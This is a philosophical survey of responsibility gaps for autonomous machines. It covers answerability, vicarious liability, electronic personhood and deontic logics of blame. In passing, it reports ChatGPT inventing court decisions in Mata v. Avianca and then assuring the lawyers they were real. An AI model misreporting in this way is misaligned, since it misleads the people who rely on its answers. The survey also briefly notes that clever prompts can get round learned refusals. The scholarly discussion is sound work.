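Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think the real problem lies in the machines. They accept something like the risk argument, holding that harms done by autonomous machines can be blameless and that any blame is indirect and falls on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. But they also hold that a machine should pose no more risk than is morally acceptable. When it poses more, they say there is a "control gap", meaning that the machine's actual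 control over what it does is worse than the reasons-sensitive control it ought to imitate. The warehouse robot, for example, steers and pushes efficiently but does not respond to the fact that one of the low objects in its way is a person.

This is useful to engineers because it identifies something they can repair before anyone gets hurt, but it does not settle who is to blame if they fail to do so. In a later paper, *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and say it distracts from control. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) is less dismissive. It calls the current concept defective and proposes splitting it into two, one for gaps in knowledge and one for misaligned control.

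### Too many people to ask

Daniel Tigard argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with machines. These practices include asking people for their reasons as well as blaming them, and a developer may be able to give reasons for a design even if nobody deserves blame for what the machine did. But giving reasons may not be enough to close the gap in blame, as Da Silva says of rules requiring explainable AI.

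In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener bases his account on answerability, the duty to give reasons. On his view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. His model is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through bad luck. The child's parents are entitled to hear from the driver what happened. "I did my best, but I failed" may be enough, but it would be callous of the driver to say that the accident had nothing to do with him.

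In support, Kiener adapts an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason to do something remains even when we fail to act on it. For example, parents who cannot take their children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. The driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, but he can still do the next best thing, which includes facing the child's parents.

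An accident with a self-driving car can leave many people in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol has written software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. The same goes for testers, designers and safety consultants who contributed. So Kiener thinks AI produces an abundance of responsibility. This creates a dilemma, since it is impractical to demand answers from everybody and unjust to single out a few.

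In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply the account to software agents. They imagine the leader of a research group whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour and forwards an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person. She could not have checked every message without defeating the purpose of having the agent. She owes an explanation but does not deserve blame if her instructions protected what her role required her to protect, such as confidentiality, and she reviewed the agent's work often enough. If she was careless, she may deserve blame as well. If her instructions were adequate but the software did not carry them out, the provider has to answer for the mistake.

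The leader and the provider may each owe a full answer for the same mistake. Baum and colleagues consider this manageable, because the only remaining question is whom to ask and in what order. But they leave out cases with several agents and several people in charge, where the dilemma is likely to be worst. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the supposed gap reduces to one of two older problems: many people each contributed a little, or a group is responsible as a group.

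In the careful version of the warehouse accident, the maker and the firm both owe the injured worker an answer. The supervisor's position in the original accident is less clear because failing to watch is an omission, and Kiener does not try to settle how his account of causing harm applies to omissions.

An obvious objection is that there is still no one to blame. Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only where responsibility is needed but absent. Given a fair and workable system for getting answers, he sees no need for blame unless the answers reveal a fault. Someone who wants wrongdoers to suffer will disagree, but has little to object to when no one did wrong. Kiener is better read as showing how to live with blameless harms than as finding someone to blame for them.

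### Machines that cannot follow norms

In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) argues that humans bear all the responsibility because machines cannot bear any. Sarma claims that to be governed by norms, a system must treat some acts as forbidden whatever it might gain from them, and must be able to stop when it is about to commit one. According to Sarma, language models trained on human feedback can do neither. People rank a model's answers, a second model turns the rankings into a single score, and training then pushes the first model towards answers with higher scores. Sarma concludes that the model can trade anything that counts towards the score for something else. For example, it will give up accuracy worth 100 points for user satisfaction worth 101.

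One of Sarma's examples is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They had asked ChatGPT whether the decisions were real, and it said they were. Sarma thinks the mistake was the lawyers', because they treated a text generator as a witness. Sarma calls the responsibility gap a "mirage" and concludes that responsibility stays with the designers who build such systems, the deployers who decide how people will use them and the operators who are supposed to check the results.

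The technical part of the argument is open to doubt, because the score shapes a model during training but the finished model does not normally calculate it before each answer. Training on a single score could, in principle, produce a model that refuses certain requests whatever is offered. Sarma replies that learned refusals are only heavily weighted preferences, which is why clever prompts can get round them. Such prompts show that current refusals are unreliable. But people also break rules they regard as absolute, and we do not conclude that the rules never governed them.

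Even if machines cannot follow norms, humans do not necessarily bear all the responsibility for what machines do. Sparrow also holds that the machine cannot be responsible, and uses this to argue for a responsibility gap. A storm cannot be responsible for anything either, but that does not make a human responsible for the damage it causes. Sarma still needs something like the risk argument to show that the machine's incapacity makes humans responsible.

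Sarma also warns that as AI systems produce more work, employers may give the people checking it less and less time, until they can only glance at it to see whether it looks right. An operator in that position has little real control, like a supervisor watching forty robots, so much of the blame should move from the operator to whoever set the quotas.

### Being responsible and being held responsible

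Oimann and Tollon think the two sides have made little progress because they rely on rival theories of responsibility. Before P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper "Freedom and Resentment", philosophers commonly assumed that facts about people, such as whether they could have acted otherwise, settle whether they are responsible, and that we should hold people responsible only if they are. Strawson reversed this order by explaining what makes people responsible in terms of our practices of holding them responsible, which include reactions such as resentment.

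Oimann and Tollon place Sparrow in the older camp because he looks for capacities such as autonomy and control, and finds that nobody has the right ones. They place Danaher and Himmelreich there too, although they read neither as accepting a general responsibility gap. Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh start from our practices, which can change as machines do, and see no gap either. Oimann and Tollon found nobody among the authors they examined who starts from practices and believes there is a gap.

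This explains why Sparrow and Tigard talk past each other. It does not explain why Sparrow and Himmelreich, who agree that responsibility depends on control, disagree about whether control over a risk is enough. It also does not settle whether an explanation can replace blame. Both questions would remain even if everyone accepted the same theory of what makes people responsible.

The choice of theory does affect what counts as evidence. Surveys of whom people blame show only what people believe if responsibility depends on capacities, but they may be evidence of who really is responsible if it depends on practices. That could be a problem for the view that some human is always responsible, because Oimann and Tollon note recent studies in which people tend to hold machines morally responsible. Strawson's followers can reply that a reaction must also be fitting, since small children would not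 become responsible just because most people began to blame them. But they then have to explain why blaming a robot is unfitting, which is hard to do without mentioning capacities the robot lacks.

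## The view that responsibility can be assigned by rule or taken on

In the careful version of the warehouse accident, perhaps nobody deserves blame for the broken leg, but someone could still answer for it. A legislature could make the firm pay for such injuries, or an engineer could visit the worker and promise to find out what happened. Several philosophers and lawyers think such measures can close responsibility gaps. They disagree about whether the person who steps in takes on the blame, a duty to explain, or only the cost of compensation.

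### Answering for what someone else did

Employers have long had to pay for harm done by their employees, a rule lawyers call vicarious liability. In a British case from 1942, the driver of a petrol lorry threw away a lighted match while making a delivery and caused an explosion. The employer was liable even though the driver was smoking for his own pleasure. The usual test, as quoted in Open Casebook, a collection of American teaching materials, is whether the employee committed a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue) "while acting within the scope of employment".

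*Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2022) uses the term "vicarious responsibility" for any case, legal or moral, in which one party is responsible for what another did. For example, if a girl ruins a classmate's new jeans, people expect her parents to offer to pay. The idea looks odd because we usually think people are responsible for what they do themselves, and it looks unfair because the party who has to pay may have done nothing wrong.

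To remove the oddity, Glavaničová and Pascucci point out that the party who contributed to a harm need not be the one who is liable for it. A small child who breaks an expensive vase in a hotel, for example, has no duty to pay. In vicarious responsibility, that duty falls on someone else. They reject the theory that the law treats the employee's act as the employer's own, partly because this is a fiction and partly because it lets the employee drop out of the picture. Their definition keeps the two parties apart. A party A is vicariously responsible for a state of affairs P if and only if:

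1. P is an instance of some prohibited kind of outcome in a set X.
2. An entity B causally contributed to P.
3. A is voluntarily involved in a relation R with B.
4. The outcomes in X fall within the scope of R.

In one example, Andrew's cat Bailey bites his neighbour Colin. Pets are not supposed to hurt people, and owning a pet includes preventing or making up for such injuries. Andrew chose to own Bailey, so he is vicariously responsible for the bite, however careful he was.

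Since B can be an animal or a company, it can presumably also be a robot. In the warehouse, A is the firm, B is the robot and R is the relation between a deployer and its machine. X includes the general outcome that a robot injures someone on the floor, and P is the worker's broken leg. The firm is therefore responsible even if it took every precaution. Glavaničová and Pascucci follow the legal theorist Peter Cane in calling this "liability regardless of fault". An employer may also be at fault, for example by hiring a driver it knew to be reckless, but its vicarious liability does not depend on that.

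### Why the bearer must have had a choice

The third condition is meant to make the arrangement fair. Glavaničová and Pascucci arrive at it after finding problems with the usual justifications for making employers pay. Employers are often richer than their workers, but so are many people who had nothing to do with the accident. Employers often control their workers, but an airline cannot control everything its pilots do. The threat of paying may make employers more careful, but this does not explain why they must pay even when they have taken due care.

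The most popular justification in the courts is enterprise risk, the idea that a business should pay for harm that results from the risks it introduces. Critics point out that this seems to apply equally to independent contractors, for whom businesses are not usually liable. The idea also fits charities badly. A children's home creates some risk of abuse by its staff, but the children might be in much more danger on the streets, and heavy liability could force the home to close.

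Glavaničová and Pascucci prefer to start from the relationship between the party who pays and the party who did the harm. The legal scholar Jason Neyers thinks that an employment contract contains an implied promise to cover losses the worker incurs on the job. Glavaničová and Pascucci drop the promise but keep the idea that the employer's liability stems from its own decision. Someone who lends a car may have to answer for the borrower's bad driving, but the owner of a stolen car should not have to answer for the thief's. People usually enter these relationships because they benefit from them. On this account, though, the decision rather than the benefit justifies the burden, so the account covers charities as well as businesses.

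The definition rules out some possible bearers of responsibility but does not determine which of the rest should be responsible. The maker chose to build the robot, the firm chose to use it, and the supervisor chose to take the job. All three could meet the definition if the rules included injuries caused by robots in the scope of their relation to the machine. Glavaničová and Pascucci leave that scope open, so lawmakers still need some other reason to pick the firm over the supervisor.

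A rule may assign responsibility to the wrong person. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* notes that the law may hold the nearest human operator liable when someone else was responsible. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* describes this problem in medicine, where a doctor may not be able to tell how a program reached its recommendation. It cites an argument that focusing liability solely on clinicians is unfair, since many other people designed, bought and approved the system.

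A doctor whose hospital installs a program and expects everyone to use it has chosen to work with it only in a thin sense. Glavaničová and Pascucci also draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that people cannot complain about the results of choices they made under the right conditions. Voluntary involvement makes liability fair only if the person had a reasonable chance to refuse, and probably some idea of the risks too.

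### Makers of defective machines

In a second paper, *Vicarious liability* (2022), Glavaničová and Pascucci apply the idea to AI systems with design defects. They think it is fitting for someone to bear the legal consequences when such a system does harm, but they find nobody who clearly fits. They propose making the manufacturer vicariously liable and offer two versions of the rule.

The narrower version would be easy to add to existing law because it keeps the employment relation. *Vicarious liability* describes the test as an act or omission within the scope of employment that affects a legally protected interest, such as a person's physical safety. The broader version would require changes to the law because it replaces the scope of employment with the purpose for which the manufacturer designed the machine, and counts the machine itself as the party that acted.

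The two versions would treat the warehouse accidents differently. In the original accident, an engineer at the maker skipped a test, and the narrower version could make the maker liable for that omission if it wronged the worker. In the careful case, no engineer did anything wrong, so only the broader version could make the maker liable. The robot broke the worker's leg while carrying shelving, the job its maker designed it for. If burglars had used it as a battering ram and hurt a guard, the injury would probably fall outside the machine's purpose.

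It is less clear that the robot in the careful version had a design defect, because it picked up its dangerous habit only after leaving the factory. One could say the defect was letting it keep learning around people without limits on what it could learn. If that does not count as a defect, the proposal does not cover the kind of case that worried Matthias most.

The broader version also needs a standard for judging what the machine did. An employer is normally liable only if the employee committed a tort, which often means the employee was careless. A robot cannot be careless in the ordinary sense, so a court could instead ask whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a tort. This test works when a robot pushes a load into someone's leg, but is harder to apply to a system that directs sixteen lifts at once, because no person does that job.

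Glavaničová and Pascucci see more problems with making owners or users vicariously liable. They point out that the modern doctrine does not depend on control and is usually justified on the ground that an enterprise benefits from the risks it creates. This justification fits a manufacturer better than someone who owns a robot vacuum cleaner. But it also fits a firm that runs forty robots to save on wages, so it does not show that the manufacturer alone should pay.

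### The commander who accepts the blame

Champagne and his co-author Ryan Tonkens accept that an autonomous weapon can do things for which no programmer or officer would ordinarily be responsible. In 2015 they proposed a "blank check", in which a sufficiently senior and well-informed commander or politician agrees in advance, as a condition of holding the post, to take the blame, and if necessary the punishment, for whatever the weapons do.

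Supporters of this view compare taking on responsibility to accepting a job, which brings new duties, and to consenting to an operation, which brings some responsibility for its risks. The second comparison may count against them, though. A patient who develops a known complication after careful surgery may have no right to complain, but nobody blames the patient for it. Consent seems to change who has to bear a bad result without making anyone guilty of it.

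Kiener criticised the proposal in 2022, arguing that it cannot work for blame because blame implies that the person was at fault. If the commander was not at fault, agreeing to be blamed does not make blame fitting, just as people do not become worthy of hatred by declaring that they are. If the commander was at fault, for instance for sending out a weapon without proper safeguards, blame is fitting whether or not the commander agreed to it.

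Criminal law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, so Champagne and Tonkens might fall back on claiming that the commander can be punished without being at fault. Kiener replies that such offences are usually minor and carry little stigma, whereas shooting people who are trying to surrender is a war crime. The commander's freedom to turn down the post makes punishment somewhat fairer, but that decision comes only once, before anyone can foresee what the weapons will do. If commanders could accept or refuse responsibility more freely after taking the post, punishing those who accepted would be fairer, but others might refuse and leave the responsibility gap open.

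### Volunteering to answer

Kiener proposes that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, even if they cannot take on the blame. They then have to explain what happened, and may also have to check on the victims and make sure it does not happen again. For the sake of argument, Kiener assumes that an AI system has done harm and that nobody yet has this duty. Someone can then create the duty by saying that they take it on, much as making a promise creates an obligation.

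Kiener's argument builds on David Owens's account of promises. If you promise to help me move house, I gain some authority over you, because I can hold you to the promise or release you from it. Owens thinks promises bind us because people have an interest in having this kind of authority and in being able to give it to others. Kiener thinks victims have a similar interest in being owed an answer. Being owed one shows that what happened to them was more than bad luck for an insurer to handle, and it gives them a say in what happens next.

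Unlike the commander's agreement, taking responsibility can happen after the harm as well as before. But only people who had some part in developing or using the system can do it. A stranger who claimed responsibility for the broken leg would probably insult the worker. The engineer who designed the robot's learning system could say "I will answer for this", and the worker could then insist on an explanation or choose not to.

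The engineer may not want to take responsibility, but Kiener says that doing so is sometimes a duty, especially if the harm is severe and nobody else could do it in a meaningful way. Employers could also make it a condition of certain jobs. This would be a milder form of the commander's blank check, since the person who agrees to it can expect to have to answer difficult questions but not to go to prison.

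A more serious objection is that the declaration may be unnecessary. If the worker badly needs an explanation and the engineer can easily give one, the engineer may already have a duty to give it. Kiener answers that the worker's need does not usually create a right to an explanation from this engineer in particular. The need also cannot make an apology fitting, because apologising involves admitting responsibility.

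The point about apologies is a problem for Kiener. If an apology admits fault, the engineer cannot make it fitting by declaring something, for the same reason that the commander cannot accept blame. If it only acknowledges involvement, the engineer could apologise without declaring anything. The point about rights is stronger, and it applies even if there is no responsibility gap. On the account in *AI and Responsibility*, many people may already owe the worker an answer, and the worker may not know whom to ask. It would help if one of them agreed to answer for the group.

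### Parents, pets and programmers

Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that some people have to take responsibility whether or not they volunteer. Suppose a child at a family dinner angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap. The parents did not do it, but we expect them to apologise, help clean up and make sure the cousin is all right. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had misunderstood what it is to be a parent.

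Goetze explains this by "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one's own agency ends and another's begins. The parents' past choices helped shape how the child behaves. Similarly, developers choose the data a system trains on, decide what it gets rewarded for and judge when it has learned enough. The system may then do something that none of them wanted, but their choices still helped shape what it did.

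In one of Goetze's examples, armed drones mistake a mountain village for an insurgent base and kill a girl who is talking to a friend on a walkie-talkie. It may be impossible to show that any developer, officer or politician is to blame, but they should still apologise, explain what happened and offer compensation if they can. The developers should also fix the system, or perhaps stop working for the military. Refusing to do any of this can be a further wrong.

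| Proposal | Who takes responsibility | What they take on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Glavaničová and Pascucci on vicarious responsibility | A party that chose its relation to whoever did the harm | Liability, such as a duty to pay |
| *Vicarious liability* | The maker of a machine with a design defect | Legal liability |
| Champagne and Tonkens | A senior commander or politician who agrees in advance | Blame and punishment |
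| Kiener | Someone involved with the system who volunteers | A duty to answer, without blame |
| Goetze | Developers and others entangled with the system | Duties to apologise, explain and make amends, without blame |

According to Goetze, entanglement is stronger when the connection is more important to a person's identity, which is why parents usually owe more for their children than citizens owe for their governments. This is hard to accept in the case of engineers, because one who loves the work would owe the victims more than a colleague who did the same work but thinks of it as just a job. It would be better to tie the duty to how much each engineer shaped the system, as the rest of Goetze's account suggests.

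The account also covers apologies and explanations more fully than compensation. Few programmers could pay for years of medical care, and it would be odd to ask them to when their employer made the profit. To be compensated, victims still need something like vicarious liability.

### Naming the machine

A rule could also assign responsibility to the robot itself. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. This status concerned paying for damage, not deserving blame, and the resolution did not itself change the law.

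Lawyers who take this idea seriously often compare robots to companies. *Corporate Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) quotes Lawrence Solum's observation that companies are legal persons and can commit crimes even though they are not human. If the law can treat a company as a person, it can do the same for a robot.

List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that the similarity between organisations and robots is more than a legal convenience. List defines an intentional agent as something that represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both representations. Economists and political scientists explain what firms and states do by attributing beliefs and goals to them. List argues that if we cannot explain an organisation's behaviour in any other way, we have a provisional reason to think it really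 is an agent. The same reasoning can apply to a robot.

List thinks an AI system could bear responsibility only if it were a moral agent. Being an intentional agent is not enough, since many animals are intentional agents too. Regulators should therefore allow autonomous systems to make high-stakes decisions only if engineers have built them to be moral agents or someone else has agreed to take on the liability.

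*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, argues that the first option requires too much of engineers and that there are other ways to check whether a system is good enough. It also argues that agreements to transfer liability can plausibly fill a responsibility gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. This resembles Kiener's point about the commander. Signing an agreement can settle who pays, but it does not make the signer morally responsible without some other reason to hold them responsible.

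The comparison with companies may support holding the robot's maker responsible instead of the robot. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, argues that an organisation can be responsible for a harm over and above its members, and that recognising this may fill some gaps left by the members' individual responsibility. The ferry disaster looks like such a case. If the maker is a moral agent in its own right, we may be able to blame it without deciding anything about the robot. That would not help if the maker, as an organisation, had also taken every reasonable precaution.

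### No money, no suffering and a place to hide

One practical objection to making a robot liable is that it has no assets, so the worker could sue it, win and collect nothing. A legislature could deal with this by requiring every robot to have insurance or a fund of its own, but the money would have to come from the maker, the firm or their customers. Requiring the firm to insure itself against injuries by its robots would have the same effect without creating a new legal person. It might also be better for victims. If the robot's fund held £50,000 and the worker's losses were £200,000, the worker could recover the other £150,000 only if someone else were liable.

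Another objection is that a robot cannot suffer punishment, which is why Sparrow refused to blame the machine. Goetze compares blaming a computer to the Persian king Xerxes having the sea whipped for bad weather. Thomas Hellström suggests that systems trained by reinforcement learning may respond to something like praise and blame. Goetze replies that retraining such a system is more like retraining a badly raised dog, which we can do without holding the dog responsible.

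Defenders of machine punishment again appeal to companies, which cannot feel pain either. Samir Chopra and Laurence White suggest that punishing one artificial agent could educate others that are intelligent enough, just as companies take notice when a court punishes another company. But companies take notice because the people who run them do not want to lose money or their jobs. For one robot's punishment to change how another behaves, the second robot would have to care about something it could lose, or someone would have to reprogram it after seeing what happened to the first. Reprogramming it would make the warehouse safer even if nobody had punished the first robot. *Forms of Robot Liability* concludes that punishing robots is at present neither coherent nor practical, and suggests extending corporate responsibility to cover robots that companies control and use for their own benefit.

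The objection with the most political force is that makers could avoid responsibility by blaming their machines. An article on AIhub argues that people deflect responsibility from themselves by calling a system a moral agent when it merely works without supervision. A firm might tell the injured worker that the robot made its own decision and that any complaint should go to the robot's insurer.

Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, replies that the law can hold more than one party liable for the same damage. It already does so when several people together cause an injury, though the victim cannot recover more than the total loss. Criminal law can also convict both the person who commits a crime and the person who instigated it. So holding a robot liable need not release anyone else from liability. This is a good answer to the claim that a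 shield is unavoidable. But if the firm and the maker both remain fully liable, it is hard to see what the worker gains from being able to sue the robot as well.

Waltermann argues that some common reasons against holding robots liable are bad ones, but does not claim that robots should be liable. One such reason is that robots are not "real" agents. Law is a human invention, so it can treat a robot as an agent whether or not it is one. Waltermann also doubts that humans are agents of the kind people imagine. In a 2005 study, people compared a man and a woman as candidates for police chief, one described as streetwise and the other as well educated. They tended to rate the man as better qualified whichever description he had, but believed they were judging on experience or education. Waltermann argues that if people can be this wrong about their own reasons, intuitions about who really acts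 are a poor basis for law.

Evidence of this kind may be a reason to blame humans less, but it does not improve a robot's understanding of what it has done. If the purpose of liability is to compensate the victim, though, the robot's understanding does not matter, and lawmakers can choose whichever arrangement works best. Bartosz Brożek and Marek Jakubiec predict that rules making machines responsible would not be used in practice because they are too far from how people ordinarily think. Waltermann calls this an open empirical question and suspects that people could get used to such rules.

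### What a rule cannot create

A legislature can give the firm a legal duty to pay for the broken leg, but it cannot make people blameworthy by declaring them so. The supervisor in the careful version would deserve no more blame after such a declaration than before. This is a decisive objection to Champagne and Tonkens if they mean that an agreement alone can make a commander blameworthy.

Glavaničová and Pascucci do not say that the liable party deserves blame, so showing that it is blameless is no objection to their view. They borrow Scanlon's distinction between what people owe others because of their past choices and whether an action is theirs in the way that makes moral criticism appropriate. A firm can owe a worker money in the first sense without being open to criticism in the second. Goetze objects that strict liability "solves the wrong problem", since it does not tell us how to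 regard the people who have to pay. That is fair if the problem is blame, but a worker who cannot pay the rent may be more concerned with compensation.

Rules can still affect who deserves blame by changing what people ought to do. Suppose a new law requires firms to retest their learning robots every month. If a firm skips a test and its robot then injures someone, the firm may deserve blame for an omission that would have been excusable before the law, because it now has a clear duty and a warning that such robots can change. Similarly, a firm with a fair duty to compensate the worker may deserve blame for refusing. But refusing would not make it blameworthy for the broken leg if it had done everything it should have beforehand.

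When a rule assigns responsibility to someone, people may take this as evidence that the person is guilty. The commander in Champagne and Tonkens's proposal would be especially easy to scapegoat, having already agreed to accept the punishment.

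## Blame as the breach of a norm

A law that makes a firm pay for its robots' accidents is of little use unless someone can work out when and to whom it applies. Logicians and computer scientists have tried to define blame precisely enough for a program to do this. Under their simplest definition, whoever broke a norm is to blame. If the warehouse rules required the supervisor to watch the floor and the supervisor read the news instead, the supervisor is to blame. The definition covers blame under a given set of rules, not moral blame.

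Rules also specify what should happen after a breach. Standard deontic logic, which treats something as obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world, handles such rules poorly.

### Chisholm's puzzle

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man whose neighbours need help:

1. The man ought to go and help his neighbours.
2. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming.
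3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

These sentences seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Together they suggest that he ought not to say he is coming. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only once he has failed in his duty to go.

Pigozzi and van der Torre use a variant with the same structure to show that three natural translations into standard deontic logic fail. Here g means "he goes", t means "he tells them", and → means "if … then".

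| Sentence | First translation | Second translation | Third translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | O g | O g | O g |
| 2 | O(g → t) | O(g → t) | g → O t |
| 3 | ¬g → O¬t | O(¬g → ¬t) | ¬g → O¬t |
| 4 | ¬g | ¬g | ¬g |
| Result | Contradiction | 3 follows from 1 | 2 follows from 4 |

In the first translation, sentence 1 means that he goes in every acceptable world, and sentence 2 means that he tells his neighbours in every acceptable world where he goes. So he tells them in every acceptable world, which gives O t. But sentences 3 and 4 give O¬t, and the standard logic does not allow both.

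The second translation avoids the contradiction by making sentence 3 trivially true. He goes in every acceptable world, so there are no acceptable worlds in which he stays at home, and any claim about such worlds is true. O(¬g → t) is true for the same reason, so the logic gives no guidance to a man who has stayed at home.

The third translation has the same trouble with sentence 2. In standard logic, an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. He does not go, so "if he goes, he ought to tell them" would be true even if there were no rule about telling.

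### Why compensation has the same shape

Every rule on compensation sets out what to do after something happens that should not have. Suppose that a worker ought not to get hurt, that the firm ought not to pay compensation if the worker does not get hurt, that it ought to pay if the worker does, and that the worker gets hurt. On the first translation, these statements imply that the firm both ought to pay and ought not to.

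The second of these rules may look too strict, since we would not normally forbid a firm to give money to a healthy worker. A similar doubt arises when Lawniczak and Benzmüller (2025), in *Logical Modalities within the European AI Act*, put Article 20 of the Act into Chisholm's form. The article requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take corrective action, such as a recall, if a system does not comply. Their version adds that providers must not take corrective action if the system does comply, though they mention a suggestion that "need not" would be better.

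The standard logic still leads to a contradiction if the rule is softened. Paying compensation for an injury implies that there was an injury. If the firm ought to pay, it pays in every acceptable world, so the worker gets hurt in every acceptable world. This contradicts the rule that the worker ought not to get hurt.

One remedy is a conditional operator, O(p | q), which means that p ought to hold given q. O(p | q) is true if p holds in the best worlds where q holds. We can rank worlds with no injury and no payment at the top, and worlds with an injury and no payment at the bottom. The best worlds with an injury are then those in which the firm pays, so the rules no longer contradict one another.

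But the firm still needs to know what to do now. We know that the firm ought to pay if there is an injury, and that there has been one, so we want to conclude that it ought to pay. We might also reason that there ought to be no injury, and that the firm ought not to pay if there is none, so it ought not to pay. Accepting both inferences brings the contradiction back. For compensation, we should clearly keep the first, since a court has to start from what happened.

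Adding times to the formulas also helps, because the duty not to injure comes before the accident and the duty to pay comes after it. This would not solve every version of the puzzle. Pigozzi and van der Torre cite a rule that there should be no dog, but that if there is a dog, there should be a sign. Adding times doesn't help there, because the dog and the sign can be present at the same time.

Contrary-to-duty obligations still take work to handle in practice, although some researchers think so many solutions now exist that they are no longer a challenge. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026), which presents a new formal treatment of obligations, leaves breaches and the duties to repair them for later. Lawniczak and Benzmüller encoded some of the AI Act's contrary-to-duty rules in a conditional logic, and software could reason with them. They had more difficulty when they also tried to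 record whose duty each one was, and the more flexible of their two methods had trouble with contrary-to-duty rules.

Recording who holds each duty matters for rules such as Article 36 of the Act. Under that article, if an organisation appointed to assess AI systems fails in its obligations, the authority that appointed it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the appointment.

### Three norms for two parties

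*Synchronous Agents, Verification, and Blame* (Kharraz, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a logic for contracts that covers both breaches and the parties who commit them. At each time step, two parties, called 0 and 1, each attempt some actions, and an action succeeds only if both attempt it. Attempting an action can mean letting the other party do it. If one robot tries to charge its battery and the other stays out of its way, both count as attempting the charge.

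The logic has three norms, each with one party as its main subject. For party 0 and an action a, they are:

- O₀(a), an obligation, which the parties satisfy if both attempt a.
- F₀(a), a prohibition, which they satisfy if at least one of them does not attempt a.
- P₀(a), a permission, which they satisfy unless party 0 attempts a and party 1 does not.

The permission is stronger than the one in standard deontic logic, because it is a right that party 1 must respect. The table shows which party is to blame for each pattern of attempts.

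| Who attempts a | Under O₀(a) | Under F₀(a) | Under P₀(a) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both | No breach | Party 0 | No breach |
| Only party 0 | Party 1 | No breach | Party 1 |
| Only party 1 | Party 0 | No breach | No breach |
| Neither | Party 0 | No breach | No breach |

If neither party attempts an obligatory action, only party 0 is to blame. Kharraz and colleagues reason that party 1 had no duty to cooperate with an action that party 0 was not attempting.

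This gives a sensible result for the supervisor's stop button. Let party 0 be the supervisor and party 1 the robot. The robot stops only if the supervisor presses the button and the robot obeys. Under O₀(stop), the supervisor is to blame if they never press the button, but if they press it and the robot drives on, the robot is to blame instead.

The treatment of prohibitions is less convincing. Suppose robot 0 must not enter a closed aisle, and party 1 controls the gate. If robot 0 drives at the gate and party 1 keeps it shut, there is no breach, though criminal law often punishes attempts. If party 1 opens the gate, robot 0 takes all the blame. For party 1 to share the blame, the contract would need a separate prohibition on party 1.

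### Two robots and a package

To deal with compensation, Kharraz and colleagues add a reparation operator, ▶. In the contract C ▶ C′, C′ comes into force only when someone breaks C. The parties break the whole contract only if they break C′ too. A rule that the firm must keep the floor clear or else pay a fine would have this form. Chisholm's contradiction does not arise, because the duty to pay begins only after the firm has broken the first duty.

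The main example has two factory robots that put packages on shelves. Each has a sensor for new packages. When a robot detects one, the two must lift it together and then put it on a shelf. Between packages, each robot has the right to go and charge. When robot 0 detects the package, the rule for lifting is O₀(lift) ▶ O₀(lift), with a matching rule for robot 1. The reparation is the same duty again, so the robots get a second chance to lift the package.

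Three short runs show how the blame works. In each, the robots respect each other's right to charge in the first step, and robot 0 detects a package in the second.

| Third step | Fourth step | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only robot 0 tries to lift | Only robot 0 tries to lift | Breach, and robot 1 is to blame |
| Only robot 0 tries to lift | Neither tries to lift | Breach, and robot 0 is to blame |
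| Only robot 1 tries to lift | Both lift | No breach of the whole contract, but robot 0 has one mistake |

In the last run, the robots repaired the breach, so the contract still holds. But repairing a breach is worse than never committing one, so the logic assigns each party a "mistake score" that includes repaired breaches. The score can be used to compare two robots that both keep their contracts when one of them regularly has to repair breaches to do so.

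The result of the second run is harder to accept. Robot 0 takes the blame for the final breach because it gave up after one try, even though robot 1 did not help on either occasion. Under C ▶ C′, the final blame depends only on who broke C′. The score would also show robot 1's earlier failure, so anyone who uses this logic to assign blame should look at both the final blame and the score.

Kharraz and colleagues also show how to turn a contract into an automaton, a diagram of states with arrows for what the parties might do. If the behaviour of both robots is known in advance, a program can check whether they could reach a state where one of them is to blame. The automaton can become exponentially large when duties depend on complicated patterns of earlier events.

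### A breach with nobody to blame

Kharraz and colleagues prove that parties can break a contract without any of them being to blame. In the simplest case, a contract both requires and forbids robot 0 to lift at the same step, so the robots break it whatever they do. In the logic, two contracts conflict when the parties have not yet broken either, but every possible next step would break at least one of them. Nobody is then to blame for the breach that follows.

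This is a responsibility gap in the formal sense, caused by faulty rules rather than by machine learning. The people who wrote the rules are not parties to the contract. If a contract contains no conflicts and no clause that is impossible to satisfy, at least one party is to blame for every breach, and sometimes both are. For example, if robot 0 must both lift and scan, it might fail to lift while robot 1 refuses to help it scan.

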